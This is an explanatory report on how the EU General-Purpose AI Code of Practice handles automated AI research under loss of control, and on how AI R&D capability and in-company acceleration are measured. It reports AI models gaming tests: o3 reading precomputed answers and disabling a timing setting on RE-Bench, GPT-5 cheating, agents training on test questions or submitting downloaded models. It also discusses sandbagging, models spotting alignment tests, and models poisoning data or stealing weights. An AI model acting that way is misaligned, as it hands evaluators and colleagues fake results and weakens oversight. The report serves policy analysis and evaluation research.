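The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* dropped the warning about acceleration in March 2025. The chairs instead described the danger of autonomous AI research as the "unpredictable emergence" of powerful models without adequate safeguards. They also restored the name "loss of control" and removed large-scale discrimination from the list, which left four risks.

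The final text defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists self-improvement and "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems" among the possible causes.

| Version | Named risks | Place of automated research | Danger described |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 6 | Its own entry | Much faster, unpredictable AI development |
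| December 2024 | 5 | Under loss of human oversight | Much faster, unpredictable AI development |
| March 2025 | 4 | Under loss of control | Powerful models emerging unpredictably, without adequate safeguards |
| July 2025 | 4 | Under loss of control | People unable to direct, modify or shut down a model |

Dropping acceleration from the text may matter more than losing a separate entry. Under the December wording, a company assessing human oversight would still have had to consider the speed of its research, whereas the final wording lets it treat speed as relevant only if it might lead to a model that people can't control.

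### Why the chairs moved it

The chairs gave no specific reason for the move. In their notes on the second draft, they reported clarifying that "model capabilities are not risks in themselves". This may partly explain the move, since the ability to do AI research is a capability and loss of control is an outcome. But hacking is also a capability, and cyber offence stayed on the list. The difference may be that a cyberattack harms its victims directly, while research does harm only through what it produces.

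The criteria in the second draft do not explain the move either. The chairs favoured risks that major international frameworks recognised, that companies could assess, and for which someone had already demonstrated a partial assessment method. Automated research arguably met all three criteria. Recital 110 suggests some international recognition, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published thresholds for it by then. The criteria also favoured risks that develop fast enough to outpace safeguards or that are hard to reverse, two of the main worries about automated research.

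With the third draft, the chairs explained that they had focused the list on risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, and that other laws or other parts of the AI Act dealt better with some of the risks they had considered. This plausibly explains why they dropped discrimination, but it does not explain why they had moved automated research three months earlier, and they named no other law that dealt with it.

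The most likely explanation, though the chairs don't give it, is that automated research overlapped with loss of control. In the first draft, both entries concerned powerful models that developers might not be able to predict or manage. Keeping both would have made companies assess many of the same scenarios twice.

### Where the Code still covers it

Automated research appears in the final text's definition of loss of control and in Appendix 1.3, which lists possible sources of systemic risk. "Capabilities to automate AI research and development" is one of 14 model capabilities on that list, and self-improvement is part of another. A company must consider these sources when it identifies the risks its model poses.

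The company must also look for systemic risks beyond the four specified ones. It starts from broad types of risk, such as risks to public security or to society as a whole, and draws on examples that include major accidents and the concentration of power. It has to consider incidents, near misses and any relevant information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, so the AI Office could press companies to examine automated research without a change to the Code. Signatories also accept that they should extrapolate from current trends in research and development when they identify risks. This gives the Code more room to cover future dangers than NIST's profile has.

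The AI Office should learn some of what happens in a company's research from the company's reports. Before a company releases a model in the EU, it must explain how it has used and expects to use the model, including "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". It must also outline how it will develop the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI systems. For its most capable models, it usually has to update the report at least every six months. If a company lets one model write most of its successor's training data and grade the results, the AI Office should find out, even if the public gets only a summary.

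A company must also review its safety framework early if it can reasonably foresee that a major change in how it develops its models will make the risk from at least one model unacceptable. Handing most research to AI agents could qualify, though the company would be the first to judge whether it does.

The Code covers sabotage more directly. It counts AI models among possible "insider threats" and requires companies to guard against models that steal their own weights or interfere with training. Companies must, for example, check training data for signs of tampering. In the third draft, the chairs gave an example of an unacceptable level of risk in which a model poisons the training data of future models and plants backdoors in code. The final text omits this example, but its security rules still address the danger.

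### What a separate entry would require

For each specified risk, a company must develop scenarios of how the harm could happen and test its model. Qualified outside evaluators must normally test it too, but the company can go ahead without them if it searches early and finds none. The company must also define "systemic risk tiers", which are measurable levels of risk based at least partly on what the model can do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The company must describe the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimate when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far. It may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it judges the risk acceptable, with a margin for error.

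All this applies to loss of control, but a company doesn't have to set a tier for automated research within that risk. It could base its tiers on how well a model evades monitoring and never say how much automation would be too much. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework comes close to doing this, because its top tier for loss of control requires stealth as well as great capability.

A company can also decide for itself that acceleration is a further systemic risk. It must then assess that risk separately, but if tiers are unsuitable it can use other criteria instead, which it can't do for a specified risk.

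| Duty | Now, as a possible cause of loss of control | If a company identifies acceleration as a further risk | If the Code named it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess acceleration separately | No | Yes | Yes |
| Develop scenarios for harm from acceleration | Only as part of loss of control | Yes | Yes |
| Set measurable tiers for it | No | Yes, unless tiers are unsuitable | Yes |
| Forecast when a model will reach the next tier | No | Only if it sets tiers | Yes |

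Even if the Code listed automated AI research separately, it would not limit how fast research could go, because companies choose their own tiers and decide what risk is acceptable. A company could set its next tier at a tenfold speed-up and reach it only after years' worth of progress. But the tier would have to be measurable, so Google DeepMind's "substantially accelerating" would probably be too vague.

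### Does it belong under loss of control?

One argument for the current arrangement is that a model that does excellent research is far more dangerous if it also deceives its overseers or seeks power. Assessing these traits together encourages a company to consider what a model would do with the access that research requires. But combining AI research with misalignment doesn't require dropping the research thresholds. Google DeepMind kept its research thresholds when it merged the two subjects.

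Another argument is that a short list lets companies concentrate on a few dangers. Other categories besides automated research also lost their place. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, objected that the selected risks no longer included discrimination or privacy, even though the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly covers fundamental rights. The Act's wording supports that complaint more strongly than any complaint about omitting automated research, which the definition does not mention.

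The argument for a separate entry is that acceleration can do harm even if every model does what people tell it to do. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. At the pace in OpenAI's Critical threshold, a company would produce a new generation of models every four weeks, or 20 business days, so a model's successor would already exist when evaluators finished testing it. About six generations would pass between half-yearly reports to the AI Office, and 13 between yearly reviews of the company's safety framework. People could still direct, modify and shut down all these models, so the Code's definition of loss of control would not apply, but the company might have little idea what its latest models could do.

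The Code would partly protect the public in this situation, since the company would have to complete a full assessment before releasing each model in the EU. If a model could help someone make a pathogen, the company would have to address that under the entry for biological weapons. But the company would assess dangers only one model at a time. It would never have to ask whether its research has become too fast for its testing, and in the meantime it may use untested models to build the next ones.

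Concentration of power is harder to fit into the four specified risks, because it can happen even if the models follow every instruction. The Code mentions it only as an example for companies to consider when they look for further risks, and a company that stands to gain the power has a conflict of interest in judging that risk.

Theft does not depend on misalignment either. The Code's third draft required security at RAND level 3 or higher. The final text lets companies set their own security goal, which must cover insiders and outside attackers without state backing. It describes these outsiders as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. Companies must also consider their models' current and expected capabilities and other likely attackers, which could include states. Google DeepMind's framework links security to models'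 research ability, but the Code doesn't require companies to do this.

The loss of control category thus fits sabotage and weakened oversight reasonably well, but it fits acceleration and concentration of power poorly. A separate entry for automated research would fix this most clearly. A smaller change would keep automated research under loss of control, restore the warning about acceleration, and require at least one tier for acceleration. This would avoid most of the duplication and still make companies say how much acceleration they could safely handle.

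### Models that stay inside the company

The AI Act mainly regulates models on the EU market, so it is unclear how far it covers research inside a company. Article 2(8), as reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or enters service. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

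Other passages suggest wider coverage. Article 55 requires companies to address risks from a model's development and use as well as from its sale. Recital 97, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts some models that companies use only for internal processes, but adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". However, it then repeats the exception for research before release. Recital 114 calls for evaluations "in particular" before a model's first release, which leaves room for earlier ones.

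How far the rules reach depends on what the company does with the model:

- **It sells the model in the EU and also uses it for research.** The Code covers both, because it defines "use" to include use by the company itself.
- **It uses the model internally for months and then releases it.** Signatories promise to assess risks throughout development, with lighter tests along the way, but the full assessment is due only before release. By then the model may have done months of research.
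- **It never releases the model.** The Code probably does not apply to the model itself. The AI Office might still learn about it from reports on other models that it helped to build.

AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* argues that models used only for internal AI research fall outside the Code, and calls this "a crucial gap for loss-of-control scenarios". The criticism is fair for a model that never leaves the company, but it applies less to one that is later sold, because the company must then report how it used the model internally.

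The chairs had tried to narrow this gap. The third draft would have required a company to consider notifying the AI Office if it put a powerful unreleased model into "significant internal use", or used one solely to develop another model for the EU market. The duty was weak, since the company only had to consider notifying, but its wording described automated AI research almost exactly. The final text contains no such provision.

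The law is not entirely clear on this point. The exception for models "used for research" seems meant for models that people are still studying and building. A finished model that does the work of a research team is also used for research, but in a different sense. The AI Office could argue that such a model helps provide a commercial product and is therefore more than a prototype. In the third draft, the chairs deliberately left open whether using a model this way would count as placing it on the market.

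The answer could also affect incident reporting. Under the Code, a company must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face in July 2026 would seem to qualify, but if the agents ran on an unreleased model, its developer could dispute whether the duty applied.

### Enforcement and revision in 2026

The duties for new general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. As Gil Gasiola explains, the Commission informally gave signatories a one-year grace period, in which the AI Office would treat incomplete compliance as good faith and help them correct it. That period has ended, and under the Act's original timetable the Commission could begin to fine providers of general-purpose models in August 2026.

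The AI Office does not appear to have announced any enforcement action over automated research, or any revision of the Code that would name it. When the Code came out, the chairs recommended reviewing it regularly, such as every two years, which would put the first review in mid-2027. They also proposed emergency updates for very rare cases, having reserved them in the third draft for an imminent threat of large-scale, irreversible harm. Anthropic's declaration in November 2026 that it had met its own threshold would probably not be enough by itself to justify an emergency update.

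The AI Office can act before a review, because signatories agree to interpret the Code in line with the Office's guidance. It could advise companies to set a tier for automated research, or it could explain when internal use counts. To do this well, it would need to know what is happening inside the leading companies. The chairs warned in July 2025 that it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to follow the frontier of AI development. They recommended creating a specialist foresight unit and increasing the AI safety unit's staff to 100.

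## How is a model's ability to do AI research tested?

Testers give a model an AI research task that a person could also do, along with a computer and a time limit, and then score the result, usually automatically. By late 2026 the best public models matched or beat skilled people on most of these tasks. But the tests mostly leave out the parts of research that are hard to score, such as choosing what to study, so a high score is weak evidence that AI could take over research as a whole.

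### One task from start to finish

A typical task is to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model, which means training an existing model a little further on new data. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to do this with AI help. In 2024, METR gave a similar task to people and AI agents, working separately.

The tester connects the model to a scaffold, software that lets it run commands, edit files and see the results. The model gets instructions, the slow script, suitable chips and a limit on how long it may work or how much text it may generate. Its faster script must still produce essentially the same trained model as the slow one.

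A sensible agent starts by measuring. It might find that the chips sit idle a third of the time, waiting for data, so it prepares the data in advance, runs the script again and checks that the trained model hasn't changed. Then it might switch to less precise arithmetic or remove a step that needlessly saves the model to disk and reloads it. Some changes break the script and the agent has to undo them. With an hour left, it must decide whether to risk a larger rewrite.

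In METR's 2024 version, a script as slow as the original scores 0 and one as fast as METR's own strong solution scores 1. The scale is logarithmic:

score = log(original time ÷ new time) ÷ log(original time ÷ METR's time)

Suppose the original script takes 240 seconds and METR's takes 120. An agent that gets the time down to 170 seconds scores about 0.5, and one that gets it down to 60 scores 2. Each halving of the time adds the same number of points.

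Finally, testers need a human baseline. People with relevant skills attempt the same task with the same tools, so testers can tell whether a score of 0.5 is what a beginner or an expert would get.

### Contests, research engineering and replication

OpenAI's MLE-bench (2024) consists of 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate machine learning model for a given dataset. The human baseline is each contest's original leaderboard. The best agent at the time, built on OpenAI's o1-preview, did well enough for at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the contests, and in about twice as many when it had eight attempts at each. Kaggle contests are very different from frontier research, because the organisers have already chosen the problem, collected the data and decided how to measure success.

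METR's RE-Bench, from the same year, is closer to what engineers at AI companies do. Its seven tasks include the fine-tuning script, a scaling experiment and optimising a kernel, a small program that carries out one calculation on a chip. METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts. When both had two hours in total, the best agents scored four times as high as the people. With eight hours, people were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent.

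Agents could try many ideas quickly and cheaply, but they gained less from extra time than people, who kept learning about the problem. Agents did best where one clever solution was enough. On the kernel task, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each found a solution that beat all nine human experts' solutions. METR warned at the time that its tasks were smaller than real research engineering, with clearer goals and faster feedback.

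OpenAI's PaperBench (2025) tests whether an agent can reproduce published research. The agent reads one of 20 papers from a leading machine learning conference and must write all the code and run the experiments without seeing the authors' code. The authors helped break the papers down into 8,316 small requirements, and a language model grades the agent's work against them. The best agent scored 21%. On three of the papers, machine learning PhDs reached 41% after 48 hours, while o1 scored 27%. PaperBench covers longer projects than the earlier tests, but the agent works from an idea that somebody else has already shown to work.

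### Tests built from the companies' own work

A model may have seen the answers to public benchmarks in training. Companies can partly avoid this problem by building tests from their own records. For one test, OpenAI takes a code change that an employee made, restores the code to its earlier state and asks the model to make the change. Hidden tests then check whether the new code works. Another test uses 20 problems that each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day, such as a training run with strange results. The model gets the code and the records of the run and has to find the cause. GPT-5 solved 2% of these problems in August 2025.

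OpenAI's second test is unusually relevant because it measures whether a model could have removed a bottleneck that slowed the company down. But it has only 20 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by five percentage points. Outsiders also can't inspect the problems.

Anthropic's internal research suite tests models on tasks such as speeding up kernels, training small models faster and forecasting time series. Anthropic defines some of the cut-offs by how long a person would need to reach the same result. On the kernel task, it estimated that an expert would need 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speed-up. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speed-up in early 2026. On a task to speed up the training of a small language model, the model achieved a 34-fold speed-up, while Anthropic expected a person to need four to eight hours for a fourfold one. Anthropic still placed Opus 4.6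 below its lower threshold, relying partly on a staff survey because the test results were no longer enough to decide.

### Agents that train models

In several newer tests, agents carry out a larger part of AI development. In PostTrainBench (2026), an agent gets a small "base" model, which can continue a text but isn't much use as an assistant, and has ten hours on one H100 chip to improve it through further training. The agent has to find or create training data, choose a method, run the training and fix whatever goes wrong. The testers then measure how well the trained model does at mathematics, coding and other tasks.

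In the test results published in March, the best agent's models averaged 23%, compared with 51% for the original companies' own trained versions of the same base models. Agents did much better when they could concentrate on one skill. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained a Google model to score 89% on a test of using software tools, compared with 67% for Google's own version. This comparison favors the agent, because Google's version also has to be good at many other tasks.

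In September 2026, METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 on a "budget" version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. This was one of five tasks METR ran during ten business days of access before the model's release (METR, 2026). Another task used a collection of conceptual arguments that people had rated. METR wanted to know whether AI was dramatically accelerating research at Anthropic, and stressed that it was not checking whether the company had complied with any threshold. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, but METR approved the final text.

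The speedrun has an advantage over most benchmarks because people compete in it for their own reasons and keep improving the record. METR has also used the public competition to distinguish human contributions from those of agents.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

These scores are on different scales, so a rise from 20% to 40% on one test can't be compared with a threefold speed-up on another. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed a common scale called the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes in 50% of attempts.

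METR first pays software engineers, machine learning specialists and security experts, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks. For each task, METR takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. If too few people succeed, METR estimates the task's length.

Then a model attempts each task six times. METR's staff look for cheating, correct the scores and fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task. The formula is

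chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)<sup>k</sup>)

where t is the human time, h is the model's horizon and k measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and k is 1, the model should succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is then two hours and its 80% horizon is half an hour.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, not to how long a model can work alone. Agents usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks and isn't 50% on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results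 on the rest.

The human times also come from people who are new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need far less time, and the best engineers at AI companies would probably be faster still.

#### How solid the trend is

METR's estimates of how fast time horizons grow depend partly on the choice of tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger suite of 228 tasks, 31 of them at least eight hours long. The change shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, although the margins of error overlap.

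| Measurement | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, January 2026 suite | 197 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023, original suite | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Since 2023, January 2026 suite | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| METR's November 2026 study | About 3.6 months | About 10 times |

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a forum post, accounted for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less reliable. If METR's human times were systematically off by as much as individual people differ from each other, a 10-hour horizon could really be 4 hours or 23 hours. Counting failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%, because the times from successful attempts understate the difficulty of tasks that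 many people fail. The post couldn't rule out that METR had stronger people do the harder tasks, which might change the trend itself.

A more basic problem is that the time a task takes humans may not be a consistent measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks that take two. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. In the lower range, a small improvement in a model's ability could look like a large one.

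### METR's results in November 2026

By spring 2026, METR was running out of tasks that the best models could not do. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported that her employer, METR, estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

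METR then created harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the longest horizon had been about an hour. The paper also found that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

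In January, Cotra predicted that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, she thought her software engineering forecasts were much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is slightly above her January prediction, although METR measured it on different tasks.

The new horizons are based on weaker human data than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) points out that the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates. This is hard to avoid, because METR would otherwise have to pay several experts for days of work on each task, and some of the experts would fail. Faisal also cites a press report that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, it would be well above METR's 27 hours.

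METR also included tasks that a computer can't score. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers judged the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Models are also improving at designing evaluations. METR rated the best models "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, and it now rates recent ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". But METR has only a few tasks of this kind and no scale like the time horizon for them, so it can't yet say how fast models are improving.

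### What low and high scores can show

A low score can be strong evidence that a model isn't close to replacing a research staff, for example if it can't speed up a training script even with good tools and plenty of time. In 2025, Anthropic treated failure at software tasks of two to eight hours as enough to rule out that a model had reached its AI R&D thresholds. The best public models now do much longer tasks, so that test could probably no longer rule this out for them.

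Even a low score is convincing only if the tester got the model's best work. Opus 4.6 achieved its 427-fold speed-up with an experimental scaffold, and it did less than half as well with Anthropic's standard one. A model could also underperform on purpose. In 2025, METR had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning and judged that the model had probably not done so. Deliberate underperformance may be harder to rule out in future because recent models are increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests. METR researchers found this in November 2026, and METR's *Notes* record it.

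High scores are harder to interpret, for several reasons.

#### Tests wear out

Once most models solve most of a test, it can't distinguish models that are good at research from those that are excellent at it. This is partly why OpenAI had replaced older self-improvement tests by the time it assessed GPT-6 Astra. A capability threshold is most useful just before a model reaches it, but by then models can often solve most of the existing tests. New tests take a long time to make, particularly if each task takes an expert a week.

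#### Models cheat

In 2025 METR found that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of its attempts at RE-Bench tasks. When METR asked it to write a faster kernel, o3 searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring program had already calculated, and returned it. It also disabled a setting that METR needed to time the program properly. On METR's other tasks, o3 cheated in less than 1% of attempts. The rate may have been higher on RE-Bench because models could see the scoring code, as people doing real research often can.

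Reviewers later caught GPT-5 cheating many times too, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). In PostTrainBench, some agents trained their models on the test questions, and others downloaded a finished model and submitted it as their own. METR can lower a run's score only if it catches the cheating, so a high score might reflect skill at exploiting flaws in the test. An automated researcher that habitually cheated would do more harm than good, because its colleagues would build on fake results.

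Developers can also raise a model's scores without the model cheating. *How to game the METR plot* notes that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, and that their topics were public. Many of the longer ones were cybersecurity contests, so a company that trained its models on such contests could lengthen their measured horizon without making them better at anything else. This could happen by accident, because companies have good commercial reasons to train models on software and security tasks anyway. METR's larger suite reduces this problem.

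#### Checkable tasks are the ones models practise

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check each answer, because the model can then practise millions of times. Automatic tests also need answers that a computer can check, so they measure models on the kind of work that training improves most. Progress on these tests probably overstates progress on other kinds of work.

METR has evidence of this from ordinary programming. In early 2026, it asked software maintainers to review code that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark, and that had passed the benchmark's automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half of it. Earlier, Kwa and colleagues scored tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear goals or a changing environment, and found that models did worse on messier tasks.

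More recent models have the same weakness. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that score highest on its index of AI capabilities. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on the tasks its employees give them than on METR's original suite.

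Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He estimates that the 80% horizon for real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart imply horizons 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine and six hours. These ratios are uncertain because Naam compares the companies' figures with extrapolations from an index of capabilities, not with METR's own measurements. Employees may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hold the internal horizons down. But even if the gap were a tenth as large, an agent that can do a day's work on METR's tasks would often need help with a much shorter job in a real research team.

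Even the companies' internal figures are based on tasks that a person chose. To test whether a model can pick a good research direction, someone would have to let it choose one, then pay for the experiments, wait months to see whether the idea worked, and repeat this often enough to rule out luck.

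## How can acceleration inside a company be measured?

The four main ways to find out whether AI is speeding up a company's research are to ask the staff, run trials with and without AI, count how much of the work AI does, and track how fast the company's models improve. Only the last measures acceleration, because the others measure uplift or the use of AI, and turning either into a rate of progress requires further assumptions. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

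### From testing models to watching companies

Tests of individual models can become too easy to measure further progress. CORE-Bench asks a model to rerun the code behind a published paper and reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later, according to Anthropic. Even a test that stays hard shows only what a model could do for a research team. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's thresholds depend partly on how fast progress has become, and an excellent model won't speed up progress much if experiments have to wait weeks for chips. In June 2026 Anthropic concluded that public benchmarks can't reveal AI's effect on AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies.

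Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers the public three measures: how much AI R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

Outsiders can learn a little about acceleration without access to the company. METR has examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models have made them more frequent. But a company's best training methods are secret, so they don't appear in such records.

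### Asking the staff

Surveys are cheap and can cover any kind of work, but their results depend on whether they ask about speed or value. An engineer who makes ten charts in the time one used to take is ten times faster, but hasn't produced ten times the value if nobody needed the other nine. In May, METR (2026) published a survey with one question about speed and three about value. METR considers surveys "flawed but useful", and the main flaw it identifies is that people struggle to answer complicated numerical questions accurately. Respondents have to estimate what they would have achieved without AI, which probably gets harder the longer they have worked with it.

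Anthropic's staff report large gains. The Decoder reported in June 2026 that the median answer in a survey of 130 people was a fourfold gain. In October, employees voted with emoji in informal Slack polls and estimated, on average, that Anthropic's best internal model had sped up their own work about 12 times. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). People who like the tools may be more likely to vote. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

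A real fourfold gain in productivity would matter a great deal. In its essay *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research guesses that making researchers' labour about five times as fast would double the pace of AI progress. It wants Anthropic to state precisely how large its leaders believe the speed-up is, and would ideally have a third party run the surveys or interviews.

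### Trials with and without AI

A randomized trial measures how long work takes without AI instead of relying on someone's guess. METR asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks they planned to do on their own projects, then randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. In the first trial, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and experts had forecast a cut of 38% to 39%, according to a summary on the website of 3Blue1Brown, a mathematics video channel. After the trial, the developers still believed AI had made them faster.

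That result is a strong reason to distrust surveys. It is a weak guide to late 2026, because the tools have changed so much.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| Trial and group | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
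| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

An 18% cut in time means working about 1.2 times as fast. Both newer intervals include zero effect, and METR called the data an unreliable signal. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, although a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they were holding back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several agents at once, so they couldn't easily tell how long each task had taken.

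The missing tasks can make the measured time saving much too low. Suppose a developer has 100 equally long tasks, and AI saves 10% of the time on 60 of them and 60% on the other 40. The true average saving is 30%. If the developer holds back 30 of the 40 tasks on which AI helps most, the measured saving will be only 17%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds on the true effect for these developers.

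METR listed several alternatives. It could pay more for shorter, more intensive experiments, or give everyone the same task, as it later did with the fine-tuning script described in the previous section. It could also assign each person to use AI for every task or for none, but even more AI enthusiasts would decline to take part.

Even better-designed trials would measure individual tasks, so they couldn't show whether AI helps a company get better models sooner. A company racing its competitors is also unlikely to make half its researchers give up AI for a year as an experiment.

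### Counting AI's share of the work

Companies can measure AI's share of the work from their own records, without disrupting anyone's job. Anthropic has published two such figures, which sound similar but count different things.

Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to the company's October securities filing. This figure doesn't show who decided what the code should do, who checked it, or how much it mattered. A similar figure that The Decoder reported in June included scripts, which are often small programs for a single job. Claude's share will also become less informative as it nears 100%. If it rose from 90% to 99%, the share written by people would fall by a factor of ten, from 10% to 1%, but Claude's share would rise by only a tenth.

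The amount of code is more revealing, though still hard to interpret. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that under standard economic models, this implies coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's total output. In one common model, if coding is half of a researcher's work and the other half hasn't sped up, output grows with the square root of the amount of code. Eight times the code then gives about 2.8 times the research. This assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. If AI writes longer programs for the same job, or people ask for tools they would once have done without, the real gain is smaller. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

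Anthropic's second figure is that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The figure is meant to cover research as well as code, and it counts only work that Claude led under human supervision. A project led by a researcher doesn't count, even if the researcher uses Claude at every step.

Anthropic's own models supply the ratings behind the 26% figure, so Claude is in effect rating itself, and bias could make the figure too high or too low. The rise since February is better evidence if Anthropic rated both months the same way.

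Neither share measures how much faster research has become. If Claude's 26% of the work took no time and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, because people also use AI for the work they lead, or smaller, if chips are the bottleneck.

### The trend in a capability score

The most direct approach is to measure how fast a company's models improve. Anthropic does this with the AECI, its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. This kind of index estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model together, by finding the values that best fit all the results. It can compare models tested on different sets of benchmarks, as long as the sets overlap enough. Testers can also add harder benchmarks when models master the existing ones, so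 the index can keep tracking improvement.

To look for acceleration, analysts plot each model's score against its date, fit one line to the models before a chosen point and another to those after it, then compare the slopes. The scores in this example are invented:

| Date | Score |
|---|---|
| April 2024 | 120 |
| October 2024 | 128 |
| April 2025 | 135 |
| October 2025 | 143 |
| April 2026 | 157 |
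| October 2026 | 172 |

The best-fit line through the first four scores rises 15.2 points a year. The line through the last three rises 29 points a year, so progress has become 1.9 times as fast (29 ÷ 15.2).

With so few models, small changes in the scores matter to the ratio. If the final score were 169 instead of 172, the ratio would be 1.7. If five of the 29 points came from a single unusually good model rather than a lasting change, it would be 1.6.

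The scale is a deeper problem because the spacing of its scores depends on assumptions about how difficult the tasks are. The calculation counts a rise from 157 to 172 as slightly larger than one from 128 to 142, but different assumptions can widen or narrow the gaps between scores at the top of the scale and make the same models appear to accelerate more or less.

The cause of a steeper line also can't be determined from the line alone. Epoch AI found that the best score on its original index, which covers all developers, began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. This was well before AI agents led much research anywhere, and Epoch AI noted that it roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning.

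### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

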